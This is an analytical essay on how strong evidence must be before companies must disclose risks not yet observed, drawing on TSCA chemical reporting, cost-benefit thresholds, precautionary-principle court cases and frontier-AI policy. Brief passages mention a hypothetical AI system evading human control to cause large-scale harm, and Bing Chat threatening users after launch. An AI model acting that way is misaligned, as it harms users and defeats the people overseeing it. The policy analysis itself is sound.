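# Evidence thresholds for disclosure duties about harms not yet observed

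## Disclosure duties, evidence thresholds and harms with no record

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give information about a risk to a regulator, investors, users or the public. Many of these duties apply only after something has gone wrong, as when an airline reports a crash. Others require a company to report that its product might cause an injury nobody has yet suffered. Lawmakers who write the second kind must set an evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence of danger must be before the company has to report it. US regulators of chemicals, drugs and securities have worked with such thresholds for decades, and several US states have recently written disclosure duties for developers of the most capable AI models.

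A chemical maker can have a duty to disclose a hazard even when there is no record of anyone being harmed. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, put such a case to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A laboratory gives rats a single dose of a commercial chemical through a stomach tube and watches them for 14 days. The dose that kills half the animals, known as the LD50, is 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The survivors recover, and dissection reveals nothing unexpected. There are no reports of injured workers or customers, and no information about how people are exposed to the chemical. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991), the maker had to report the result immediately.

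### The parts of a disclosure duty

EPA was applying section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). The section covers anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in commerce, including small firms. A contract laboratory that runs the rat test for a client has no duty of its own, because the client is the one dealing in the chemical.

The duty is triggered when a company obtains certain information. Under EPA's updated guidance (2003), a company obtains information once any officer or employee able to appreciate its significance has it. The evidence threshold is that the information "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company must report "immediately" to EPA, which meant within 15 working days from 1978 and has meant within 30 calendar days since 2003. EPA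 puts the non-confidential part of the report on public file and shares findings with other agencies, including the one for workplace safety. Its staff judge how worrying the finding is and whether to ask for more information. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty and possibly prosecution. EPA concedes that its guidance on how to interpret this binding duty is not legally binding.

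Section 8(e) relies mainly on a knowledge trigger, which depends on information the company holds about a risk. It also has an event trigger, which depends on something having happened. When a spill of a chemical with known toxic effects seriously threatens people, the company must telephone EPA as soon as it knows. The event is the spill, so the company must call even if nobody has fallen ill.

A status trigger needs no evidence of risk, only a fact about what the company or product is. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early. EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section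 5 of TSCA* takes a similar approach to testing. It singles out new chemicals with expected production of at least 100,000 kilograms a year, alongside set levels of release and exposure, and one of its stated objectives was to be simple and cheap to run.

Under a knowledge trigger, a company that runs no tests has nothing to report. This gap matters a good deal for harms nobody has seen. In its *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978), EPA said it did not intend to make companies search for information, but that negligence or deliberate avoidance would not excuse them. A firm could still skip an expensive study that no rule requires. Lawmakers can close the gap with a status trigger that requires every firm above some size to test or publish, though this also burdens firms whose products are harmless.

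### Hazard, exposure, probability and severity

The rat result is a fact about hazard, which is the capacity of a substance, product or model to cause harm, however likely that harm is. Whether anyone dies also depends on exposure, the contact or use that could lead to harm. A lethal powder in a sealed drum is hazardous, but nobody is exposed to it. Hazard and exposure together determine the probability of harm, and severity is how bad the harm would be. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity, as is usual in safety engineering.

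A regulator can ask for evidence of some of these and presume the others, as EPA did in the rat case. At an LD50 of 5 mg/kg or less, EPA asked companies to consider reporting immediately, regardless of exposure. Between 5 and 50, where the test case falls, it asked for a report if people were exposed to the chemical or the company could reasonably expect them to be, and it presumed exposure for any chemical already on the market. Above 50, the company had to consider further information, including exposure. Companies typically would not have reported the same 40 mg/kg result for a substance that existed only in a research laboratory.

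If toxicologists already know that a chemical causes cancer, a company may also have to report finding significant amounts of it in groundwater, even if the only new information is about exposure. Tests that show milder effects, such as skin irritation, seldom require a report. For highly toxic substances, EPA said it preferred too many reports to too few and told companies to err on the side of caution.

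### Three kinds of unobserved harm

An unobserved harm is a kind of harm that has not yet occurred, so nobody can count how often it happens. People apply the term more or less strictly, and the situations they apply it to differ in what evidence can be used instead of a count.

The chemical in the rat test is a new product with a familiar type of harm. It has not poisoned anyone so far, but toxicologists know a great deal about how poisoning works. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, supported by analogy with related substances. EPA accepts animal studies, preliminary results where appropriate, surveys of workers' health and measurements of air and water. Minor symptoms can also count, and EPA gives the example of a group of workers who feel dizzy, combined with early laboratory signs that the chemical disturbs the nervous system. A positive result in cell cultures usually needs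 corroboration.

Even good animal data require an inference from rats to people. In a memorandum on its 2005 settlement with the chemical company DuPont, EPA (2013) explained why it valued so highly a handful of 1981 results on PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used in connection with its Teflon products. The results showed that PFOA passed from pregnant women to their fetuses. Until EPA received them, it had only animal data on this transfer.

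Some events are easy to define but almost never happen, such as an airliner's systems failing so badly that it cannot land. The US aviation regulator's limit for such failures is one in a billion per flight-hour, Koessler and colleagues report, and British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per plant-year. Nobody can check limits this low by waiting for failures. If a machine has a chance p of failing in any one hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A record of n hours without failure therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Supporting a rate of one in a billion per hour this way would take about three billion hours without a failure.

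Engineers estimate the risk of an accident with no record by splitting it into component failures that are common enough to count, then combining them in a model. They also study near misses, in which most of the failures needed for an accident occurred but something prevented the rest. Both methods depend on assumptions. For example, a model that treats two failures as independent can greatly underestimate the risk if the same fire would cause both.

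When an event has no precedent, even the chain of causes is partly conjecture. Much of the concern about frontier models is about such events. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several US state laws define them by training compute above 10^26 operations. Koessler and colleagues give the examples of a terrorist who acquires a biological weapon with a model's help and, more speculatively, a system that evades human control and causes large-scale harm on its own. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence for policy should include not only observed harms but also comparisons with past cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

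For AI, the closest equivalent to a rat test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would make serious harm possible, such as giving a novice working instructions for growing a pathogen. Like the rat test, it measures hazard. Toxicologists can compare decades of animal results with the injuries that did or did not follow in people, but AI evaluators have no comparable record for catastrophes. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation.

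The boundaries between these situations are not firm. Sabotage and poisoning have long histories, and a forecaster might reasonably treat an AI-assisted attack as an old harm carried out in a new way, which would make the historical record of some use.

### How strong the evidence must be

Probability of harm and strength of evidence are different quantities, but legal language conflates them. A manufacturer might have strong evidence that a valve fails once in a million uses, but only weak evidence that a new solvent will poison one user in ten. A court could find it more likely than not that a product carries a one-in-a-million risk.

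The phrases below are listed from the lowest evidence threshold to the highest. The order is approximate because most of them have no agreed numerical value.

| Standard | What it asks for, in plain words | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| "May suggest" | A hint that would justify a closer look | EPA's 1977 proposal for section 8(e), since withdrawn |
| "Reasonable possibility" | Some actual evidence that the product caused the effect | Safety reports in US drug trials |
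| "Reasonably supports" | Evidence from which a sensible reader could draw the conclusion, even if another might not | Section 8(e) as enacted |
| "More likely than not" | Evidence that outweighs what stands against it | Ordinary civil lawsuits |
| Conclusive proof | Evidence that leaves no serious room for dispute | What EPA tells companies not to wait for |

Similar terms can also refer to different quantities. In drug safety, "reasonable possibility" concerns the evidence that a drug caused an injury, while in US accounting rules, "reasonably possible" describes the chance that a loss will occur. A law that required disclosure only when catastrophic harm was more likely than not would not cover a 10 per cent chance of mass death, however strong the evidence for that estimate.

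EPA's draft policy of September 1977 would have made companies report information that "may suggest" a substantial risk, the threshold in the top row of the table. Numerous commenters objected that Congress had written "reasonably supports", and EPA agreed and dropped the phrase from its final policy about six months later. But it maintained that reasonable support falls short of conclusive demonstration and typically arrives earlier. Under EPA's 2003 guidance, the evidence should reliably tie the effect to the chemical but need not settle whether the risk is substantial. The duty can therefore apply when a company is fairly sure that a chemical killed rats but quite unsure what it would do to people.

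That standard excludes many studies. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, DuPont told EPA in 2006 that it had failed to submit 176 toxicity studies on rats, and the agency judged that 57 of them met the test for reporting. Companies can also dispute whether a result meets the standard. EPA expected that if the PFOA case went to a hearing, DuPont would argue that the 1981 results merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted and were not conclusive of substantial risk. EPA thought it would win the wider dispute over how serious the omission was, but the uncertainty was one of its reasons for settling.

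### Why reporting and restricting need different thresholds

EPA told companies to ignore a chemical's economic and social benefits when deciding whether a risk was "substantial" enough to report. It warned them not to confuse "substantial" with "unreasonable", the term TSCA uses for risks that justify restriction. A report did not necessarily lead to regulation, and EPA's answer about the rats did not mean that the chemical should leave the market.

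TSCA also set an intermediate threshold, for ordering tests. In 1988, the Act let EPA restrict a chemical on finding that it "presents or will present an unreasonable risk", but EPA could order a company to test a chemical that only "may present" such a risk. That year, in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal appeals court held that a testing order needs a "more-than-theoretical basis". According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, Congress had wanted more than a "mere hunch" and had also meant to direct EPA's attention to chemicals about which too little was known.

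One argument for a lower evidence threshold for reporting than for restriction is that mistaken reports do less harm than mistaken bans. EPA estimated that an initial section 8(e) report takes 27 hours of work on average, while a mistaken ban can destroy a useful product. Another argument is that only the company sees its own test results. If reporting required as much proof as restriction, the regulator would not learn of a danger until there was already enough evidence for a ban, and would lose the time in which it could have ordered better tests.

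But a threshold can be so low that trivial notices overwhelm staff, and critics of the 1977 draft warned of premature and ill-considered reports. EPA counted only a little over 1,250 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-1991, fewer than 100 a year, though companies probably withheld some reports they owed. The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and silence each do, and the 27 hours understate the harm of a false alarm. DuPont's lawyers evidently expected someone to read its report as a confession. When the company belatedly sent EPA a batch of old studies, the cover letter filed with DuPont's *1971 Haskell laboratory report* stated that the submission was not an admission of any violation or an admission that the company's activities supported a conclusion of substantial risk.

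## Setting the threshold by expected costs and benefits

Economists have a standard way to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of silence. Suppose an action costs c whether or not the danger is real, and brings a benefit b only if it is. If the danger is real with probability p, the average benefit is p × b, so the action is worth taking when p × b is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/b. US courts apply a related rule in securities law when they weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude.

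The rule can also be written in terms of mistakes. Someone who acts on a false danger loses c, and someone who ignores a real one loses b − c. Acting is worthwhile when the odds that the danger is real, p/(1 − p), exceed the ratio of these losses, c/(b − c). If the second loss is 99 times the first, the threshold is odds of 1 to 99, or a probability of 1 per cent.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company suspects that its product could cause an accident costing $1 billion. Preparing and reviewing a report would cost the company and a regulator $1 million in total. If the danger is real, the report has a 10 per cent chance of averting the accident, so the benefit b is $100 million and the threshold is 1 per cent. Restricting the product would cost $200 million and avert 80 per cent of the loss, so b is $800 million and the threshold is 25 per cent. A regulator who thinks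 the danger is 5 per cent likely should want the report but leave the product on sale.

The restriction does eight times as much good as the report but costs 200 times as much, hence the gap. Both thresholds move when the figures change:

| Change to the invented figures | Threshold for the report | Threshold for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% |
| The loss is $10 billion | 0.1% | 2.5% |
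| The loss is $100 million | 10% | Never worth it |
| Each action costs twice as much | 2% | 50% |
| Each action is half as effective | 2% | 50% |
| The report has only a 1% chance of averting the loss | 10% | 25% |

If the regulator must choose between the two actions, the restriction is justified only above about 28 per cent, rather than 25 per cent. At 26 per cent, the restriction has an expected net benefit of $8 million, compared with $25 million for the report alone.

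### What a report can change

The 10 per cent figure depends on someone reading the report, believing it and having the power to act in time. If the regulator has no authority over the product and users cannot avoid it, the report averts no harm, so b is zero and no probability of danger justifies the $1 million cost on that basis. Disclosure may still help victims to sue, or make a company more careful because it knows it will have to publish, but a lawmaker who relies on those benefits has to estimate them separately.

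Economists use the term "value of information" for what it is worth to learn something before making a decision. Information has value in this sense only if some possible finding would change what someone does. Suppose the regulator in the invented example thinks the danger is 10 per cent likely, and so would not restrict the product. The company has run a test that comes out positive in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. A positive result would raise the regulator's estimate to 47 per cent, well above the threshold for restriction. Averaged over all possible outcomes, restricting after a positive result brings $64 million in benefits and costs $34 million. Learning the result is therefore worth $30 million, many times the cost of the report.

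Reports are worth most when the recipient is undecided. If the regulator starts at a probability of 1 per cent, the same positive result raises it only to about 7.5 per cent. The regulator still does nothing, so the result was worth nothing. A regulator who starts at 90 per cent would restrict the product even after a negative result, which leaves the probability at 67 per cent.

A regulator can use reports based on weaker evidence if it has cheaper options than a ban. If it can order further tests for a few million dollars, as EPA can under TSCA, a finding of 7.5 per cent may well be worth having. The threshold for a disclosure duty therefore depends partly on the powers that other parts of the law give the regulator.

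Reporting can also give regulators more time to act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should purchase an "option" to prevent it later. A report can work like an option, because it costs little now and keeps a more expensive response available. But a report is worthless if the warning comes too late, and people can die while regulators wait for better information.

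### False alarms, missed warnings and attention

The $1 million in the example covers only writing and reading the report. A false alarm costs more if someone acts on it. If 10 per cent of reports about harmless products lead to the $200 million restriction, each false alarm costs $21 million on average, and the threshold for reporting rises from 1 per cent to 17.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent do, the threshold is about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the report's $100 million benefit is already net of the cost of a justified response. The case for a low reporting threshold therefore depends on regulators not treating a report as proof, as DuPont feared they would when it wrote its cover letter.

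False alarms also take up reviewers' attention. Suppose weak reports pile up until reviewers are half as likely to act on a true one. The chance that a report averts the accident drops from 10 to 5 per cent, and the threshold for every report doubles to 2 per cent. The company that files a weak report bears hardly any of this harm. If the law punishes only failures to report, a cautious lawyer will tell the company to file even weak reports.

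A warning system can raise too many false alarms and still miss too many real cases. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases while overwhelming doctors with false alerts. Lowering the alert threshold on such a tool would catch more cases but produce even more false alerts. To reduce both missed cases and false alerts, the hospital would need a better predictor.

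People may also give missed warnings too little weight. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the burdens are immediate and the benefits come much later. A lawmaker who sets a threshold by instinct could therefore set it too high.

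### Probabilities that nobody can check

This arithmetic needs a value for p, and for an unprecedented event there may be no defensible one. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Another is to derive the probability from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, which the paper calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

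Such judgements vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong general record put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Extinction is a far greater loss than the accident in the invented example, but a reporting threshold of 1 per cent would fall between the two medians, so whether the duty applied would depend on which group the regulator consulted.

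A forecaster's record on other questions is little help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent confident that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, which is more than anyone will ever make.

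I think this argument is right about the numbers, but it has less force against reporting than against restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected to governments limiting people's freedom based on such estimates, and said that costlier policies need more justification. They recommended policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader commented that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether policies should not be helpful in that case too. This reply has some force here, because if the danger is negligible, a report whose only purpose is to avert a catastrophe wastes $1 million. Applied strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's test would therefore exclude even a very cheap duty of that kind.

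Their later work leaves room for disclosure. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan still ask for stronger justification when governments restrict activity because of anticipated harms. But they list transparency and auditing requirements among the measures that they and people more worried about AI both support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks, and they plan tests that would give early warning of AI automating AI research. None of this requires a trustworthy probability of catastrophe, and one can consistently reject the forecasts while wanting evidence that might someday improve them.

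Companies hold much of that evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in 2023. Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. The paper argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to gather, which is a particular problem if the proposed regulation is itself a duty to disclose.

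### Ranges instead of single numbers

People who cannot defend a single probability can sometimes defend a range. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this "bounded uncertainty" and gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody knows how likely each figure in the range is, but even the lowest exceeds the cost. In the invented example, putting the probability of the danger between 2 and 20 per cent would be enough to justify requiring the report and rejecting the restriction.

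A range doesn't settle whether the threshold is met if the threshold falls inside it, as 1 per cent falls inside the experts' range of 0.25 to 12 per cent. Widening a range to be safe makes this more likely. For an event with no precedent, the endpoints also usually come from the same personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

When experts disagree about p, the average of their estimates is the right figure for a single decision under the c/b rule, because the expected benefit rises in direct proportion to p. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on forecasting AI, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In particular, an average does not show the value of finding out more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that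 the invented danger has a probability of 50 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that its probability is only 0.1 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, too low to justify the restriction. Yet a report that settled which figure was right would be worth about $20 million, because one time in ten it would lead to a restriction with an expected net benefit of $200 million. Experts' disagreement can therefore be a reason to require disclosure, provided that the company's information could resolve some of it.

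### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis works out how likely the harm would have to be for the duty's expected benefits to equal its costs, without first estimating how likely the harm is. That probability is c/b, which can be calculated from estimates of the costs and benefits. Similarly, when US agencies could not put a monetary value on a rule's important benefits, White House guidance in force until 2023 told them to work out how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

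Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, considers a $5 billion rule meant to prevent a $1 trillion financial crisis. The rule is worth its cost if it has at least a 1-in-200 chance of averting the crisis. Sunstein also considers a disclosure duty that requires car makers to explain the benefits of fuel economy more clearly, at a cost of $15 million. With 12 million cars sold a year, the duty is worth its cost if it saves the average buyer at least $1.25, and most people would accept without a study that it does.

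The method works well when there is a credible lower bound on the benefit. The US Department of Justice calculated that the benefits of its rule against rape in prisons would justify the costs if it prevented 1,671 rapes a year, less than 1 per cent of the estimated 260,000. Sunstein thought the analysis broadly sound, but said the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. For a harm not yet observed, there is no such annual total, so the lawmaker knows how probable the harm must be to justify a duty but may have no idea whether it is that probable.

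Sunstein admits that without bounds or useful comparisons, an agency that goes ahead is choosing precaution, "relying on a hunch" or simply stating its conclusion. The agency can still offer a conditional justification, which states the assumptions under which the benefits would exceed the costs, and this is of some use for a disclosure duty. For example, a legislature could say that it expects one true report in ten to avert the harm, and someone could check after five years whether regulators had acted on any reports. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed break-even analysis as long as it did not divert effort from measuring the benefits.

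The way a break-even figure is presented can also mislead. In a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, the Justice Department found that one requirement would break even if users valued it at just under 5 cents a visit, and another at about $2.20. Sunstein objected that dividing a cost into such small units makes an expensive rule look cheap. At $2 a visit, an employee who goes twice a day for 300 working days accounts for $1,200 a year. A break-even probability of one in 100,000 can mislead in the same way, because readers will probably assume that the real risk is higher.

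### Very small probabilities of very large losses

The c/b rule is hardest to use when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss in the invented example were $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to one in a million for the report and one in 40,000 for the restriction. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger when neither has happened. Some people regard extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives. For them, any probability above zero would justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

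Probability ranges help little here, because a range from one in a billion to one in a hundred includes the threshold for nearly every policy. Break-even analysis gives a threshold so low that almost any frightening story seems to meet it. A thousand far-fetched stories would each trigger a report costing $1 million, and reviewers would have less time for the plausible ones.

Mistakes in the analysis also matter more. If an analyst estimates the probability of a harm at one in a billion, but one such analysis in ten thousand contains a serious error, the chance of error matters far more than the estimate, which is a reason to distrust reassuring figures as much as alarming ones.

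Sunstein's work on catastrophic risk does not solve the problem either. Sunstein describes a technology whose costs could range from zero to human extinction and whose benefits could range from zero to $2 trillion or more. There is no basis for assigning probabilities to either, so he concludes that break-even analysis cannot settle what to do. Treating every outcome as equally likely would be arbitrary, and taking precautions against the worst case might sacrifice huge benefits or create new dangers. A restriction can therefore look essential or reckless depending on which tiny probability someone includes. A report is less exposed to this problem because its costs are usually limited, though they grow if regulators overreact or if an attacker learns from the published report what a product can do.

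Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates a smaller role. They consider estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommend using them to help decide which model capabilities should require extra safety measures. Companies would then act mainly on tests of those capabilities. A disclosure law could follow the same pattern. Legislators would make the rough cost-benefit judgement once, in public, and companies would report when they found the kind of evidence the law described. A duty that applied only above some probability estimated by the company itself would reward companies for producing low estimates.

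## The precautionary principle and the evidence it still requires

The c/b rule requires at least a rough probability that a danger is real. The precautionary principle, often summarized as "better safe than sorry", is meant for regulators who lack one. Its best-known official texts and the courts require more than fear alone, although critics sometimes describe the principle as permission to regulate on that basis.

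### Harm, knowledge and response

One of the most quoted versions of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not require them to act, so a state that holds back because a measure costs too much has not broken it.

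Philosophers commonly divide precautionary principles into three parts. A harm condition sets how bad the possible damage must be, a knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence for it must be, and a prescribed response applies when both conditions are met. The knowledge condition is an evidence threshold, and it can vary enormously. Manson, reviewing *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives two examples. One requires precedents indicating that the technology causes the effect. The other requires only that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that it does not, which would be true of almost anything new.

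The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more specific about evidence than Rio. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially harmful effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has left the risk uncertain. They should at least attempt an ordinary risk assessment, including an estimate of exposure. They do not need proof of cause and effect or a numerical probability, and they should consider a minority scientific opinion if the people who hold it are credible.

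Other versions require less evidence. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, drops Rio's requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a European conference on the seas that went further, declaring that if the worst case was serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity. The last row below gives Sunstein's own definition of the strong version, which he wrote to criticise it.

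| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that could breach the chosen level of protection | An identified effect and a scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | A proportionate measure, or a decision not to act |
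| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Strong version | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Minimal scientific plausibility | Regulate strictly, even at high cost |

The Commission's precautionary responses can include measures much milder than a ban, such as funding research or telling the public about a product's possible adverse effects. Whatever measure officials choose, they should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. A legislature could therefore defend a disclosure duty as a precautionary measure in its own right, even if it did not intend to restrict the product.

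### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers in the EU used to mix small amounts of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, into feed because it made animals grow faster. Pfizer Animal Health was the drug's only producer, according to the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). In December 1998 the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and Pfizer challenged the decision in court.

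Scientists knew that virginiamycin could make bacteria in farm animals resistant to it. Because it was closely related to antibiotics used in human medicine, those bacteria might well resist them too. In a Danish experiment, resistance had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. But nobody had established how often resistance moved from farm animals to people, or whether it had made any patient's treatment fail. The Council banned the additive even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed Denmark's case against it and advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

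In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. Ministers could depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. The case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes the two limits the court set on the evidence required. A risk assessment did not have to provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious, but a ban could not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Ministers could act before patients fell ill, provided that the scientific data available at the time adequately supported their suspicion.

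Evidence can fall well short of proof and still be more than conjecture. In the virginiamycin case, scientists had observed several links in the causal chain but were unsure how often the whole chain occurred. If they had observed none of the links, the ban would presumably have failed. In 1988, a US appeals court considered a "mere hunch" too little to support a TSCA testing order, and that phrase sounds much like the European court's "mere conjecture". If the two mean roughly the same thing, European ministers could ban a product on about as much evidence as EPA needed to order a test.

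### Leaded petrol and benzene

The United States has no general precautionary principle, so how early an agency can act depends on the wording of each statute. In the early 1970s, the Clean Air Act let EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. By 1979 the average was to be no more than 0.5 grams per gallon, according to Judge Wilkey's dissent in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which two other judges joined. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large doses. But people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and EPA could not show that lead from car exhausts alone had made anyone ill.

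Judges disagreed about whether that was enough. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, overturned the rules as arbitrary in January 1975. The full court reinstated them the following year in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. It held that EPA could act before any harm happened if it assessed the risk as significant. A small chance of a great harm could endanger the public, and so could a larger chance of a lesser harm. This reasoning is close to the c/b rule, although the court did no calculations.

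The D.C. Circuit also gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the statute. An agency could not count on that today, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. For air pollution, Congress had largely settled the statute's meaning in 1977 by changing the test to whether emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

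The Supreme Court was more demanding in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial solvent. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1 (*Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2011). Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little direct evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest limit it considered feasible.

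Justice Stevens's plurality opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* held that OSHA had not done enough. Before tightening the existing limit, the agency had to show that the limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk." The risk itself could be fairly small. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, while one in a billion clearly would not be. OSHA could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three other justices, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute and objected that workers would bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

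The two courts were interpreting different statutes, so their decisions do not contradict each other, but they differ in practice when evidence is missing. EPA could fill some of the gaps about lead with its own judgement, whereas OSHA lost its new limit because it had not made the finding the Court required.

The Supreme Court's stricter test applied to exposure limits. Stevens noted that OSHA could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, which would check its assumptions and provide evidence for a lower limit later. For cottonseed mills, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower dust limits would reduce, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, but the medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the monitoring without setting a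 new limit, and an appeals court upheld this in 1987. OSHA thus needed less evidence to require monitoring than to restrict exposure, although employers had to pay for the monitoring.

All these cases involved familiar kinds of harm. Doctors had treated lead poisoning, leukaemia and resistant infections for decades, and the disputes were about low doses or how the harm might reach people. The decisions are much less useful as a guide to a harm with no precedent, for which scientists have no high-dose cases to extrapolate from.

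### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein regards weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, as sensible. He objects to the strong version, which he says "leads in no direction at all" because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also delays drugs that would save lives, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

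Another example is a US proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Each year, it would have cost more than $200 million and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the EPA worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic. A rule against all risks to health would therefore prohibit both keeping the old limit and adopting the new one. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they focus on one danger and neglect the effects of the precaution.

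Requiring a minimum level of evidence does not stop the precautionary principle from supporting contradictory actions, as Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). If the evidence that the new limit would prevent harm and the evidence that it would lead people to use contaminated wells both meet the minimum, the principle supports both adopting and rejecting the limit.

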